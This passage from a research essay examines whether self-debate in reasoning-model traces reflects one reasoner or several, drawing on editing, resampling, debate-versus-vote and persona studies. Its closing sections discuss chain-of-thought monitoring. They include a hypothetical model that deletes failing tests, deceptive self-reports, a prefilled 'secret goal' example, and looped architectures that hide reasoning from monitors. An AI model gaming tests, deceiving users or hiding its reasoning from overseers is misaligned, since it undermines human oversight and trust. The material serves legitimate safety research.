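The researchers also traced what made the model write "Wait" directly after it had found the correct answer, 70, to an AIME problem. The features responsible depended mainly on the prompt's formatting and on representations from the original model. The answer contributed little, and no adapter feature seemed to check it or represent uncertainty. In this case, "Wait" looks more like an automatic output than the result of a check, but the original model's own layers could have done some checking that the method wouldn't detect.

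### An edited trace is no longer the model's own

All these experiments rely on the assumption that a model handles an edited trace the same way as one it wrote freely. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brown University, shows that this assumption can be false.

Researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add three-digit numbers step by step. In one step, "511 + 30 = 541", they changed 511 to 611 and checked what the model wrote after the equals sign. If the model relied on the written numbers, it should have written 641. In steps of this type, its answer matched the changed number only 21.1% of the time, which might suggest that the written working hardly matters.

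They then controlled the model's attention, which determines how much it draws on each earlier token. When they forced the model to use attention patterns from unedited problems, it followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 14.7% when the patterns came from other edited problems. The edit had apparently made the model rely less on the edited step, which might well have mattered in an ordinary trace.

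Zhao and colleagues also alter numbers, so their scores could understate the importance of some steps for the same reason. Rewording and word bans could instead overstate the importance of the conversation, because they force a model to continue from text it would rarely write. That may lower accuracy even if the missing conversation was useless. In von Recum and colleagues' study, a simple classifier detected reworded traces from a model's activations with up to 99.6% accuracy.

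Kang and colleagues tested simple addition, which the model may be able to do without written steps, and the effect was weaker at most other steps. Borrowing attention patterns from another problem is also artificial. Their result is still a good reason not to treat the effect of an edit as a direct measure of what the original sentence contributed, but it doesn't invalidate every editing experiment.

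### Resampling instead of editing

One way around the problem is to let the model write its own alternatives. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut a trace just before a chosen sentence and have the model continue to a final answer 100 times. They do the same from just after the sentence. They then discard continuations from the first set that begin with a sentence of similar meaning, and compare the remaining answers with those from the second set:

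importance = Σ p(a) · log[p(a) / q(a)]

Here p(a) is how often the model gives answer a when it writes something different, and q(a) is how often it gives that answer after the original sentence. If there is only one wrong answer and the correct answer's share rises from 50% to 80%, the importance is 0.22. A fall from 50% to 20% also gives 0.22, so the measure shows how much a sentence changes the answer, not whether it helps.

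Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter distillation of R1, half of them correct and half incorrect. Sentences that state a plan, express uncertainty or backtrack had more influence than calculations or recalled facts. When the researchers instead interrupted the model and demanded an immediate answer, much as Zhao and colleagues do, calculations had the most influence. A change of direction determines which calculations the model does next, even though it may contain no part of the answer.

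This is the best evidence among these experiments that some moments of apparent debate matter, although it comes from only ten mathematics problems. A single resample can also miss a sentence's influence, because the model may make the same point later. *Thought Branches* (2025), a follow-up, resamples a sentence repeatedly to measure how persistently its point returns.

Neither method tests the conversational form, because replacing "Wait, I forgot the negative case" with a sentence of different meaning removes the idea as well as the tone. The continuations that Bogdan and colleagues discard would be more useful. Some of them presumably make the same point plainly, for example "The negative case also needs checking". Researchers could compare how often the plain and conversational versions lead to the right answer. Since the model would have written both versions to follow the same text,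 a consistent difference would be hard to explain by anything except the wording.

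## Why would one model gain from arguing with itself?

When two people argue, each may know something that the other doesn't. A model arguing with itself has one set of weights and one text to draw on, so any gain must come from something other than pooling different knowledge. It could gain by searching more widely, detecting its own errors, averaging out partly independent errors, or imitating human conversations in which disagreement tends to precede correction. Experiments with people and with groups of models suggest that, within a single trace, search and error detection are the more likely explanations and averaging is the least likely.

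### Four mechanisms and what they predict

An objection may help **search** by making the model drop one approach and try another. If so, the gain should be largest on problems like Countdown, where a right answer is easy to recognise. A plain "Next combination" should work about as well as "Wait, that can't be right", and a model that doesn't argue should get most of the same gain if its attempts are as many and as varied.

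**Error detection** means noticing a mistake in text the model has already written. It improves accuracy only if the model's objections fix more answers than they spoil. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right at first, then reconsider them all. It still scores 60 if it corrects 10 wrong answers and abandons 10 right ones, but it scores 77 if it corrects 20 and abandons 3. Error detection doesn't require a second perspective, since a lone proofreader can do it.

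**Averaging** works when estimates err in different directions, because the errors partly cancel. Of the four mechanisms, only averaging needs perspectives that differ in this way. Variety also helps a search, but a single searcher can vary its own attempts. If averaging explains the gain, independent attempts followed by a vote should do at least as well as a discussion.

The last possibility is **borrowing from human conversation**. Forum threads and tutoring sessions contain many exchanges in which someone objects and a better answer follows. A model trained to continue such text may have learned this pattern as a verbal habit, which could help even when the model hasn't detected an error. If so, the wording alone should help, but adding "Wait" after a wrong step made little difference in von Recum and colleagues' tests. A direct test would compare models pre-trained with and without such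 exchanges.

### When averaging helps

Suppose n estimates are each unbiased with variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average is

s² · (r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding estimates shrinks only the second term. The table shows the variance of the average as a share of a single estimate's variance.

| Correlation of errors (r) | 3 estimates | 10 estimates | Unlimited |
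|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 82% | 80% |

If estimates have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them removes at most a fifth of the variance, no matter how many there are. Averaging also doesn't reduce a bias that all the estimates share.

Perspectives in one trace should have strongly correlated errors for two reasons. They share weights, so if the model has learned a chemical reaction incorrectly, its "planner" and its "verifier" both get it wrong. They also share a text, so the planner's earlier answer can influence the verifier's. Differences in personality don't change this much, since a nervous voice and a confident one can rely on the same false fact.

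A model is less likely to repeat a mistake if it checks its work by a different method. For example, after solving an equation, it can substitute the solution back in, which uses different operations.

Averaging two candidate answers to a reasoning problem is usually meaningless, so the nearest equivalent is a vote. If three voters are each right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single voter. If their errors are independent but each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time.

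### Human groups

Kim and colleagues base much of their argument on research about people. Mercier and Sperber hold that people are lazy and biased when they produce reasons for their own views but demanding when they evaluate other people's. Groups can then reason well because their members check one another.

This theory is awkward support for arguing with oneself, because it implies that people who reason alone tend to go wrong. Kim and colleagues address this with research suggesting that people become less biased when they imagine other perspectives. The evolutionary part of the theory is also disputable. People reason alone about routes, repairs and budgets, with nobody to persuade, so reasoning may not have evolved for argument.

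Kim and colleagues also appeal to the benefits of diverse groups. The best-known formal argument for these benefits is Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their simulations, agents search for the highest value on a ring of numbered points, each using its own set of step sizes. When one agent gets stuck, the next continues from the best point found so far. A randomly chosen team can beat a team of the best individual performers, because the best performers tend to search alike and get stuck in the same places.

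The mathematician Abigail Thompson called these arguments "fundamentally flawed" in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*. The theorem does compare rather extreme teams. As the pool of agents grows, the team of top performers becomes copies of one agent, while a large enough random team almost certainly includes every kind of agent, so the result is close to true by construction. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, a reply to Thompson, defends the theorem but accepts that her point about its dependence on randomisation is valuable.

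In the simulations, teams of the best performers can do better than diverse teams on smoother landscapes, where neighbouring points have similar values. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when.

Even if the theorem is sound, it describes a wider search rather than a debate, because the agents all agree on the value of every point. Perspectives that share one model's weights may also resemble the theorem's identical copies more than its random team.

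### Second guesses

Experiments on second guesses are a closer parallel because they involve only one person. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions, then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess at each. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either one. An immediate second guess was worth about a tenth as much as a guess from another person, and a second guess three weeks later was worth about a third as much. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with a plan registered in advance, and averaging helped again.

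The effect of the delay fits the formula, since people who have forgotten their first guess are less likely to repeat its error. There also seems to be a limit to how much one person can gain by averaging their own guesses. Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* describes an estimation task in which the error levelled off at about half that of the first guess as more of one person's guesses were averaged. Averaging over different people brought the error close to zero.

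Arguing against your own answer may help more than just guessing again. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009), 101 students estimated the dates of 40 historical events. About half then made a second estimate. The others had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and estimate again.

| Second estimate | Accuracy gain from averaging | Estimates on opposite sides of the true date |
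|---|---|---|
| Same student, plain repeat | 0.3 points | 7.9% |
| Same student, arguing against the first | 4.1 points | 13.6% |
| A different student | 7.1 points | 17.6% |

Averaging two estimates can help even when the second is worse, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the true value is 100, estimates of 110 and 80 average to 95, which is closer than either. Estimates of 110 and 120 are both too high, so their average is off by 15, the same error you would expect from picking one of them at random.

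Arguing with oneself therefore helped about half as much as asking someone else. But the students who simply guessed again often repeated their first answer, and the advantage of the special instructions disappears under accuracy measures that don't depend on how often people repeat themselves. The effect of the instructions is therefore disputed, but there is good evidence that averaging one person's guesses helps, and Herzog and Hertwig (2013) cite eight publications for it.

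The gains in these experiments came from averaging the two estimates. Self-opposition improved the second estimate by only 4.5 years, on errors of more than 120 years, and that improvement may have been due to chance. A reasoning model usually keeps one answer and drops the other, so the experiments provide little evidence on whether its objections lead it to the better answer.

### Debate against a vote

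In multi-agent debate, several instances of a model answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own. Their first answers should be more independent than the perspectives in one reasoning trace, which share a running text. If debate adds little even here, averaging across perspectives is unlikely to explain much of the benefit within a trace.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the benefit of having several answers from the benefit of discussing them. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks, then debated for two, three or five rounds under one of three arrangements. The researchers compared the answers after debate with a majority vote on the copies' first answers.

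| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of the nine debate set-ups | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote won even though it used less computation than the debates, which start with the same number of first answers and then add more text. But for Qwen, the whole lead comes from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the best debate set-up 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. For Llama, the vote stayed ahead even when arithmetic was excluded.

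To explain why discussion adds so little, Choi and colleagues model each agent's belief as a set of counts. An agent with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one believes the right answer with probability 3/5. If it reads five answers from agents with the same belief, it will see three right and two wrong on average. Its counts become six and four, and its belief is still 3/5. A single debate can raise or lower an agent's belief in the right answer, but the expected belief never changes. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

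This proof assumes that agents count answers without judging the arguments behind them, which rules out error detection. Real models do respond to arguments. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, removed parts of the messages that agents read. Qwen3.5-9B's preference shifted about twice as much when it saw the other agents' reasoning without their final answers as when it saw the answers without the reasoning.

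Choi and colleagues also show how valuable good judgement would be. They ran five-round debates in which every agent read all the others, and locked in each right answer as soon as an agent gave it. This raised Qwen's final accuracy from about 71% to 83%. Nobody can do this in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer, but it shows that the copies often gave right answers during the debate and then abandoned them.

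Batra and colleagues measured what discussion does to independence. Three copies of a model either debated or reflected alone for the same number of rounds. From the correlation ρ between the copies' correctness, the researchers calculated how many independent voters the three were worth:

n_eff = 3/(1 + 2ρ)

This is the averaging formula in another form, and a correlation of 0.8 gives the equivalent of 1.15 independent voters. On questions where the copies initially disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left them equivalent to only 1.02–1.07 independent voters in the three models tested, which means correlations of 0.90–0.97. Copies that reflected alone were still equivalent to 1.70–2.10 independent voters.

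In the shorter, three-round runs, debate was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the initial vote for two models and 0.5 points more accurate for the third, where the difference could be chance. The vote counted only first answers, so some of this small gain may come from the extra computation in debate. Debate also led all three copies to agree on a wrong answer 3.1–7.4 points more often than solitary reflection did. When a 2–1 split became unanimous, the copies settled on the original majority's answer 73–83% of the time, whether or not it was right.

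### Debate on an equal budget

A vote takes several attempts, so it is fairest to compare a single reasoner with a debate that uses the same number of tokens. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested four models on questions that require several linked facts. In one setup, a single model received the whole thinking budget. In the other, two debaters split the budget, answered, criticised each other and passed everything to a third instance for a final answer. The table averages the results over the four models and two benchmarks.

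| Token budget | One model | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

Debate did clearly better than a single model only at a budget of 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. At other budgets, the single model did about as well or better and usually used fewer tokens, since the budgets were upper limits.

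The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder benchmark. With a budget of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the single model 41.9%. The single model rose to 45.5% when Tran and Kiela asked it to consider several interpretations of the question before answering, so much of debate's lead may have come from getting Gemini to use more of its budget.

Other studies have mostly found the same thing. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) cites several matched-budget comparisons in which self-correction or one long chain of reasoning did as well as debate or better. It also cites a contrary result from a set-up where each agent has its own context.

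Tran and Kiela explain the single model's advantage with a theorem from information theory. If C is everything the single model has in view, M is a message computed from it, and Y is the right answer, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. However, the theorem concerns an ideal reader, and real models don't use long texts perfectly. When the researchers replaced 70% of the input tokens with random ones, a team working step by step overtook the single model.

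Their error analysis suggests that finding the right candidate answer matters more than arguing about it. It compares a single Gemini-2.5-Flash with a step-by-step team of the same model. On the 72 questions that only the team got right, the correct answer appeared somewhere in the team's working in 41.7% of cases and in the single model's in 12.5%. On the 124 that only the single model got right, it appeared in the team's working in 18.6% of cases and in the single model's in 42.7%. Both failed on 714 of the 1,175 questions, and there the correct answer hardly ever appeared in either's working, so criticism rarely had a correct answer to select.

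### Several viewpoints on request

If different perspectives are what make debate more accurate, assigning them to the agents should help. Choi and colleagues gave their five Qwen agents roles such as mathematician, lawyer and programmer. On school mathematics, the vote still scored higher than the best debate, 93.7% to 89.0%. On medical questions, where the roles included a doctor and a psychologist, the best debate scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%, a difference of about five questions.

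Assigning one side to disagree can do harm. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, tested three kinds of criticism on Pangu-7B, a model that can answer with or without its own reasoning. In the first, the model criticises its answer once and revises it. In the second, several instances exchange answers as equals. In the third, one instance defends an answer, another has to oppose it, and a judge decides. With the model's own reasoning switched off, accuracy changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

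| | Difficult arithmetic | School science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticise and revise | +6.1 | +5.0 | +4.9 |
| Debate as equals | +0.4 | +3.4 | +1.2 |
| Assigned opposition | −13.3 | −4.4 | −5.5 |

The method with the least social interaction did best on all three, and on the science questions it also used far fewer tokens than either debate. These results fit the idea that a model gains from detecting errors better than the idea that disagreement helps by itself. If disagreement were enough, assigned opposition should have done well, but an opponent who must object will also attack right answers.

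Li and colleagues report that outside criticism helped Pangu less when its own reasoning was switched on. Criticising and revising lowered its programming score by 4.3 points, or seven problems out of 164, and debate as equals raised its science score by 1.5 points. Perhaps the model was already doing most of the useful checking in its reasoning trace. They report only one method per benchmark with reasoning on, though, so the comparison is limited.

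Sarhan, Hegelich and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally*, had more success by combining different viewpoints. A small model describes a problem from an objective, a subjective and a conceptual standpoint, states where they differ, and merges them into a summary. Three judges then assess the summary from the same standpoints, and their criticisms are used in the next attempt. This method beat direct answering in 19 of 27 combinations of model and task, and raised accuracy as much as fivefold on one task that involves tracking changes.

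But direct answering takes a single call, while this procedure makes many. The judge was also usually a different model, GPT-4o mini, so most of the small models weren't arguing only with themselves. Sarhan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the effect of the structure from the effect of the extra calls. A fair control would let the same models make the same number of direct attempts, with the same judge choosing among them.

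### From separate copies to one trace

These experiments don't directly test debate within a trace. Perspectives in a trace don't need to pass messages, because the full working is available to each of them. But because they share that working, they don't provide the independent first answers that make a vote useful. A trace may resemble a late round of debate, when three copies are worth barely more than one voter. However, a trace can explore several options without committing to an answer, which may preserve more variety than a debate in which agents must state an answer every round.

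How a model treats text it wrote could also matter. When Batra and colleagues relabelled another agent's response as the model's own earlier answer, without changing a word, the odds of the model choosing that answer over its rival rose by a factor of roughly two to four. The first attempt in a trace is always the model's own, so the model may be less likely to correct it than to correct the same mistake by someone else. But the model also wrote the objection, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two it would favour.

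Arguing within one trace helps most clearly when a later step can use what an earlier one found, such as that a total is too high or a method has failed. The model can then use the errors it detects to guide its search, which works even if every voice in the trace has the same knowledge and blind spots. If averaging were the main benefit, it would make more sense to replace the long trace with several short ones, written separately, and take a vote.

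## Should a reasoning model be treated as one reasoner or several?

For most purposes, a reasoning model working on one problem is best treated as one reasoner that hasn't yet reached a conclusion. The perspectives in its trace share the same weights, text and final answer, and no study has shown that their views stay separate. But a single reasoner can write many sentences it doesn't end up agreeing with, so a sentence in the trace may not reflect what the model believes or intends.

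Kim and colleagues take no position on whether a reasoning model simulates a group or a single mind that imagines a group. The text of a trace can't settle the question because both could produce the same words, just as a committee's minutes could match the diary of someone who only imagined the meeting.

### Three explanations of one disagreement

R1's attempt to rewrite the sentence about hatred and fire is a test case. The "semantic fidelity checker" objects to a wording from the "creative ideator", and the trace continues, "We should avoid adding new ideas."

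The simplest explanation is the verbal habit described earlier, that R1 has learned phrases that resemble talk and is likely to write "But that adds..." after a draft. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for this explanation in *Position*. They argue that a model that writes "aha" isn't expressing a sudden change of mind, as a person might be, because it has no such internal state. In their view, its computation after writing "aha" differs from its computation before only because the text is one token longer.

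The model's weights don't change while it writes, but an argument based only on the weights leaves out its activations. The model computes new activations for every token, and these could register an error before any word about it appears. OLMo-3, for example, writes "wait" far more often after a planted error than without one. To test whether such objections are only learned phrases, researchers could plant a flaw in half of a model's drafts and examine its activations just before it writes the next sentence. If the activations didn't differ between flawed and sound drafts, the objections would be mere habit.

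A more ambitious explanation is that the model represents several reasoners internally. The best argument for this is an analogy with fiction. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of what each character knows and wants. If it can do that for Linda and David, it could do the same for an ideator and a checker.

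*Latent Agents* provides the most direct evidence that one model can contain separable perspectives. The researchers fine-tuned models on debates between several agents, then found directions in a single model's activations that corresponded to different agents. They also used the method to instil malicious agents, which they then suppressed by steering against those agents' directions. But these models had been taught to imitate separate agents, so the result doesn't show that ordinary reasoning training has the same effect. Herrmann and colleagues extracted role directions from ordinary reasoning models and found that they overlapped heavily.

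Several reasoners should also be able to believe different things at the same time. In the long Countdown trace, the model first dismissed 52 − 77 and later used it. Researchers could train a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, to estimate whether the model currently treats a negative number as useful. The estimate should switch back and forth if two reasoners disagreed and took turns, but change once and mostly stay there if one reasoner changed its mind.

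The remaining explanation is that one process weighs competing hypotheses. On this view, the trace reads like a conversation because the model has to write about one hypothesis and then the other, and English usually joins them with words like "but" and "alternatively". R1 doesn't need a second speaker to compare "hurled" with "cast". If this explanation is right, both hypotheses should be detectable in the activations before either appears in the text, and strengthening one should make the model favour it whichever role the model is playing.

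These explanations can be combined, since a model may use a learned phrase to express a competing hypothesis. The existing evidence fits that combination better than it fits several reasoners. Most backtracking in traces re-checks a single detail, which doesn't require a second point of view, and nobody has found perspectives with their own lasting beliefs in a model that wasn't trained on debates.

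### What makes something one reasoner?

People could mean at least four things by "one reasoner". The table applies each meaning to the ideator and the checker, and to two copies of a model that debate by exchanging messages.

| Test | Ideator and checker in one trace | Two copies in a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | One | One |
| Shared running text | One | Two |
| Single final answer | One | One, if they have to agree |
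| Consistent commitments | One, if later drafts respect the objection | Two, until one gives way |

Shared weights are too broad a test of whether something is one reasoner. By that test, everyone using the same model at the same moment would be talking to one reasoner, even if their conversations contradicted one another. Researchers who study debate don't use this test. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats several instances of one model as several agents when they criticise each other's answers.

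Voting among copies of a model helps only because their answers differ, so *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) goes too far in objecting that copies with the same weights can't think differently. The copies do share gaps in their knowledge, however, and the survey reports that using different underlying models was critical for performance in ReConcile, where models hold a round-table discussion. Shared weights are therefore a good guide to whether two perspectives will make the same mistakes, but not to how many reasoners there are.

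A shared running text is a more useful test. The ideator and the checker share one, and neither has private memories, unlike two people editing a document, who each remember things that never reached the page. When an ordinary language model writes a token, it can use its activations from every earlier position, whichever perspective a judge assigns that position to.

A single final answer is weak evidence that a model is one reasoner, since a jury of twelve people also returns one verdict. The answer may also contradict itself. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model confirmed the sum in its trace, but in its reply it said the sum was incorrect, then said it was correct and apologised for the confusion. The researchers suspect that the model had a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple arithmetic questions, which conflicted with its picture of a knowledgeable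 assistant.

Consistent commitments are the hardest test to pass. Disagreement alone doesn't fail it, because a writer who rejects her own draft is still one person. The line "We should avoid adding new ideas" sets a rule for the rest of the trace. If the ideator's later drafts follow that rule, the trace reads like the work of one reasoner who has learned something. If the ideator keeps adding ideas and the checker keeps objecting, there is more reason to speak of two.

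A model may also not have committed to anything yet. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then tries to guess the object. The chatbot gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without ever choosing an object. If the user regenerates its final reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well.

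In a footnote, Shanahan and colleagues suggest fixing this by letting the chatbot record an object in an internal monologue that the user doesn't see. A reasoning trace can hold such a record. So although a trace may read like several people talking, writing it can make a model behave more like one reasoner, because the model has a record of what it decided.

Researchers could use the resampling method described earlier to measure whether the checker's objection commits the model to something. Suppose that 40 of 100 continuations sampled from just before the objection end with a sentence that adds an idea. A drop to two in continuations sampled after the objection would mean that it had committed the model to something, while a count of 40 would mean that it had no effect on the outcome.

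### The character and the model that writes it

Even if a trace is the work of one reasoner, it isn't obvious who that reasoner is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic think it helps to separate a model from the characters it simulates. In their view, pre-training teaches a model to simulate all sorts of people, real and fictional, and later training selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. Anthropic wrote in a summary that a user is talking "not to the AI itself but to a character". On this view, it makes sense to describe the Assistant's beliefs and goals, like Hamlet's, even if the model itself has none.

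Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is like an alien actor that has its own goals and only plays the Assistant. An intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism selects which character the model plays at each moment.

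They are also unsure whether a model treats its trace as the Assistant's thoughts or as intermediate work that helps it write the Assistant's lines. In the first case, the ideator and the checker are both the Assistant thinking aloud, but in the second they need not be characters.

One of their experiments shows how hard it would be to tell whether a model is one reasoner or several. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promised to flip a coin and assign a task based on the result. Heads meant a probability problem, which is among the model's favourite kinds of task, and tails meant a dangerous request about poisoning a water supply. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, the post-trained model gave higher odds to the outcome it preferred, while its base model usually put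 the odds near 50%.

So the Assistant's preferences can affect text that isn't in the Assistant's voice. If the ideator and the checker seem to have the same values, they may both be the Assistant, or later training may have shifted everything the model writes toward those values.

Shanahan and colleagues defend a similar account, in which a chatbot is "role-play all the way down" and has no true voice behind its characters. They compare it to an improvising performer who keeps a range of possible characters open. But they deliberately take no position on whether the model represents these characters internally, so their account is compatible with all three readings of a trace and can't help to choose between them.

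Marks and colleagues cite evidence from inside the model, such as features for sarcasm or secrecy that change the Assistant's behaviour when researchers strengthen them. This supports the idea that a model represents a character's traits, but it isn't evidence that one trace contains several characters. They also accept that heavier training after pre-training could make the character a less complete explanation of the model's behaviour. Reasoning training rewards right answers, not staying in character, so traces are a likely place to find text that belongs to no character.

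### Is intelligence always social?

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas write that an "ostensibly singular" reasoning model contains a "community conversation". They see this as one case of a general rule that intelligence grows through groups. In their account, language let people build on what others knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy then held more knowledge than any one person could. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy. They expect the next great advance to come from large numbers of people and AI agents working together rather than from one enormous mind.

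Their account of reasoning models claims more than the evidence supports. They write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy advantage, but the steering and training experiments don't establish this. They also write that none of the models was trained to produce societies of thought, but they overlook R1's conversational fine-tuning.

The historical argument doesn't depend on these claims. Someone who thinks alone still uses a language and methods that other people developed, and a model that learned from human writing can likewise owe its abilities to society without containing one. Most of the practical proposals concern separate agents. They include agents that copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results, and institutions with fixed roles, such as judge, attorney and jury, that work regardless of who fills them. Agents with separate contexts count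 as several reasoners by the running-text test, so these proposals can be judged without deciding what a trace is.

They also appeal to the principle that no single concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. By that standard, criticism in a model's own reasoning trace is a poor substitute for an outside check, because the same weights produce both the proposal and the criticism.

Kambhampati and colleagues think that even calling the text a "reasoning trace" is a mistake. They argue that such human terms are wishful, have little evidence behind them, create false confidence and may lead researchers to study the wrong things. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) supports their view with experiments. It concludes that traces seem to help performance but don't have a meaning users can rely on, and that forcing them to be meaningful is unnecessary if the goal is accuracy.

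A model can reach a right answer in a way that its trace doesn't describe, so strong results don't refute this view. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science as "far from settled", despite models' gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Kambhampati and colleagues' scepticism does not extend to research into how the tokens help the model itself. They would object to saying that the checker was worried about accuracy, but they could accept experimental evidence that the checker's sentence changed the answer. Marks and colleagues defend human terms mainly because those terms help to predict how the Assistant will behave. That reason supports using them for the Assistant as a whole, but not for every voice that a judge finds in a trace.

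### Reading a trace for beliefs and intentions

A sentence in a trace may be a proposal that the model goes on to reject, so it is weak evidence of what the model believes or intends. Even an apparent confession may not be one. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example in stories about AI taking over the world. They find it extremely implausible that training gave the model this goal, and think the model wrote a plausible ending for a sentence about an AI with a secret.

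A monitor can raise far fewer false alarms if it distinguishes between actions a model proposes and actions it adopts. Suppose that in 1,000 coding tasks, a model's trace suggests deleting a failing test 50 times. The model rejects the idea in 45 cases and carries it out in five. A monitor that flags every suggestion raises 50 alarms, 45 of them for deletions that didn't happen. A monitor that also checks whether the model acts on each suggestion raises five. The other 45 cases are still worth recording, because a model that often considers deleting tests may at some point do it without objecting first.

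To follow a proposal, a monitor has to check whether it is accepted later in the trace and whether the final answer or action depends on it. Actions are better evidence than the text of the trace. Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish a model's calls to outside tools from the rest of its reasoning, because those calls must have a meaning outside the model. If a proposal to delete a test is rejected in the trace but the model then runs a command that deletes it, the command matters more than the rejection.

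Monitors that read activations have a similar problem. Anthropic uses probes for traits such as deception when it audits a model before release. Such a probe could be active when the model proposes to deceive a user, and equally active in the next sentence, when the model decides not to. Researchers would have to relate the probe's activity to what the model finally decides.

They may also need to track which perspective is speaking, for instance to check whether deceptive proposals always come from the same one. That is much harder, since an LLM judge often misidentifies the speaker even in human debates. It is also useful only if the perspectives correspond to something inside the model, whereas tracking what the model adopts is useful on any of the three readings.

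A model's statements about itself need similar care. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events up to 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, who would be telling the truth when he says he doesn't know. A self-report can therefore be sincere from one perspective and still mislead a user about what the model can do.

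Asking the same question in several ways, and from several points in a trace, could expose such switches. Agreement among the answers is weaker confirmation than agreement among several people, because the answers all come from the same weights.

### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

A trace shows only the reasoning that the model writes down. At the start of September 2026, The Information first reported, in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, that OpenAI had used a method called recurrent depth, or looping, in its model GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026) explains how the method works in the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*.

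In an ordinary model, each token passes through the layers once before the model writes the next token. In a looped model, a block of layers runs several times, taking its own output as input, before the model writes the next token. If a model has 100 layers and runs a block of 20 of them four times, each token goes through 80 + 4 × 20 = 160 layers. The model can still write a trace, but it can do more computation between one token and the next.

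Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without putting it into words. The term "opaque serial depth" comes from a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind. Looping and adding layers both increase this depth.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out that the increase has a limit, because a looped model doesn't build up an unlimited hidden memory over a trace, and repeating the block stops helping beyond some number of loops. In response to the reports, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had restricted looping in Astra to keep its reasoning legible. According to Kahn, several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the method further.

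Traces may also reveal less in future for reasons other than looping. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on reading its models' traces is "progressively diminishing". Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and becoming "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all".

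For the society of thought, this means that a model may have competing hypotheses even when its trace shows no debate. On a Countdown puzzle, a model that can do more computation between words might test and reject several combinations without writing them down, then write only the solution. A judge would find one perspective in that trace, although several alternatives had competed. Counts of conversational behaviours therefore can't be compared fairly between models that differ greatly in how much they can work out without writing it down.

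Something similar may already happen without looping. The models in *Latent Agents* matched or beat explicit debates between agents while using up to 93% fewer tokens. Either they had learned to carry out much of the debate internally, or most of it had been unnecessary.

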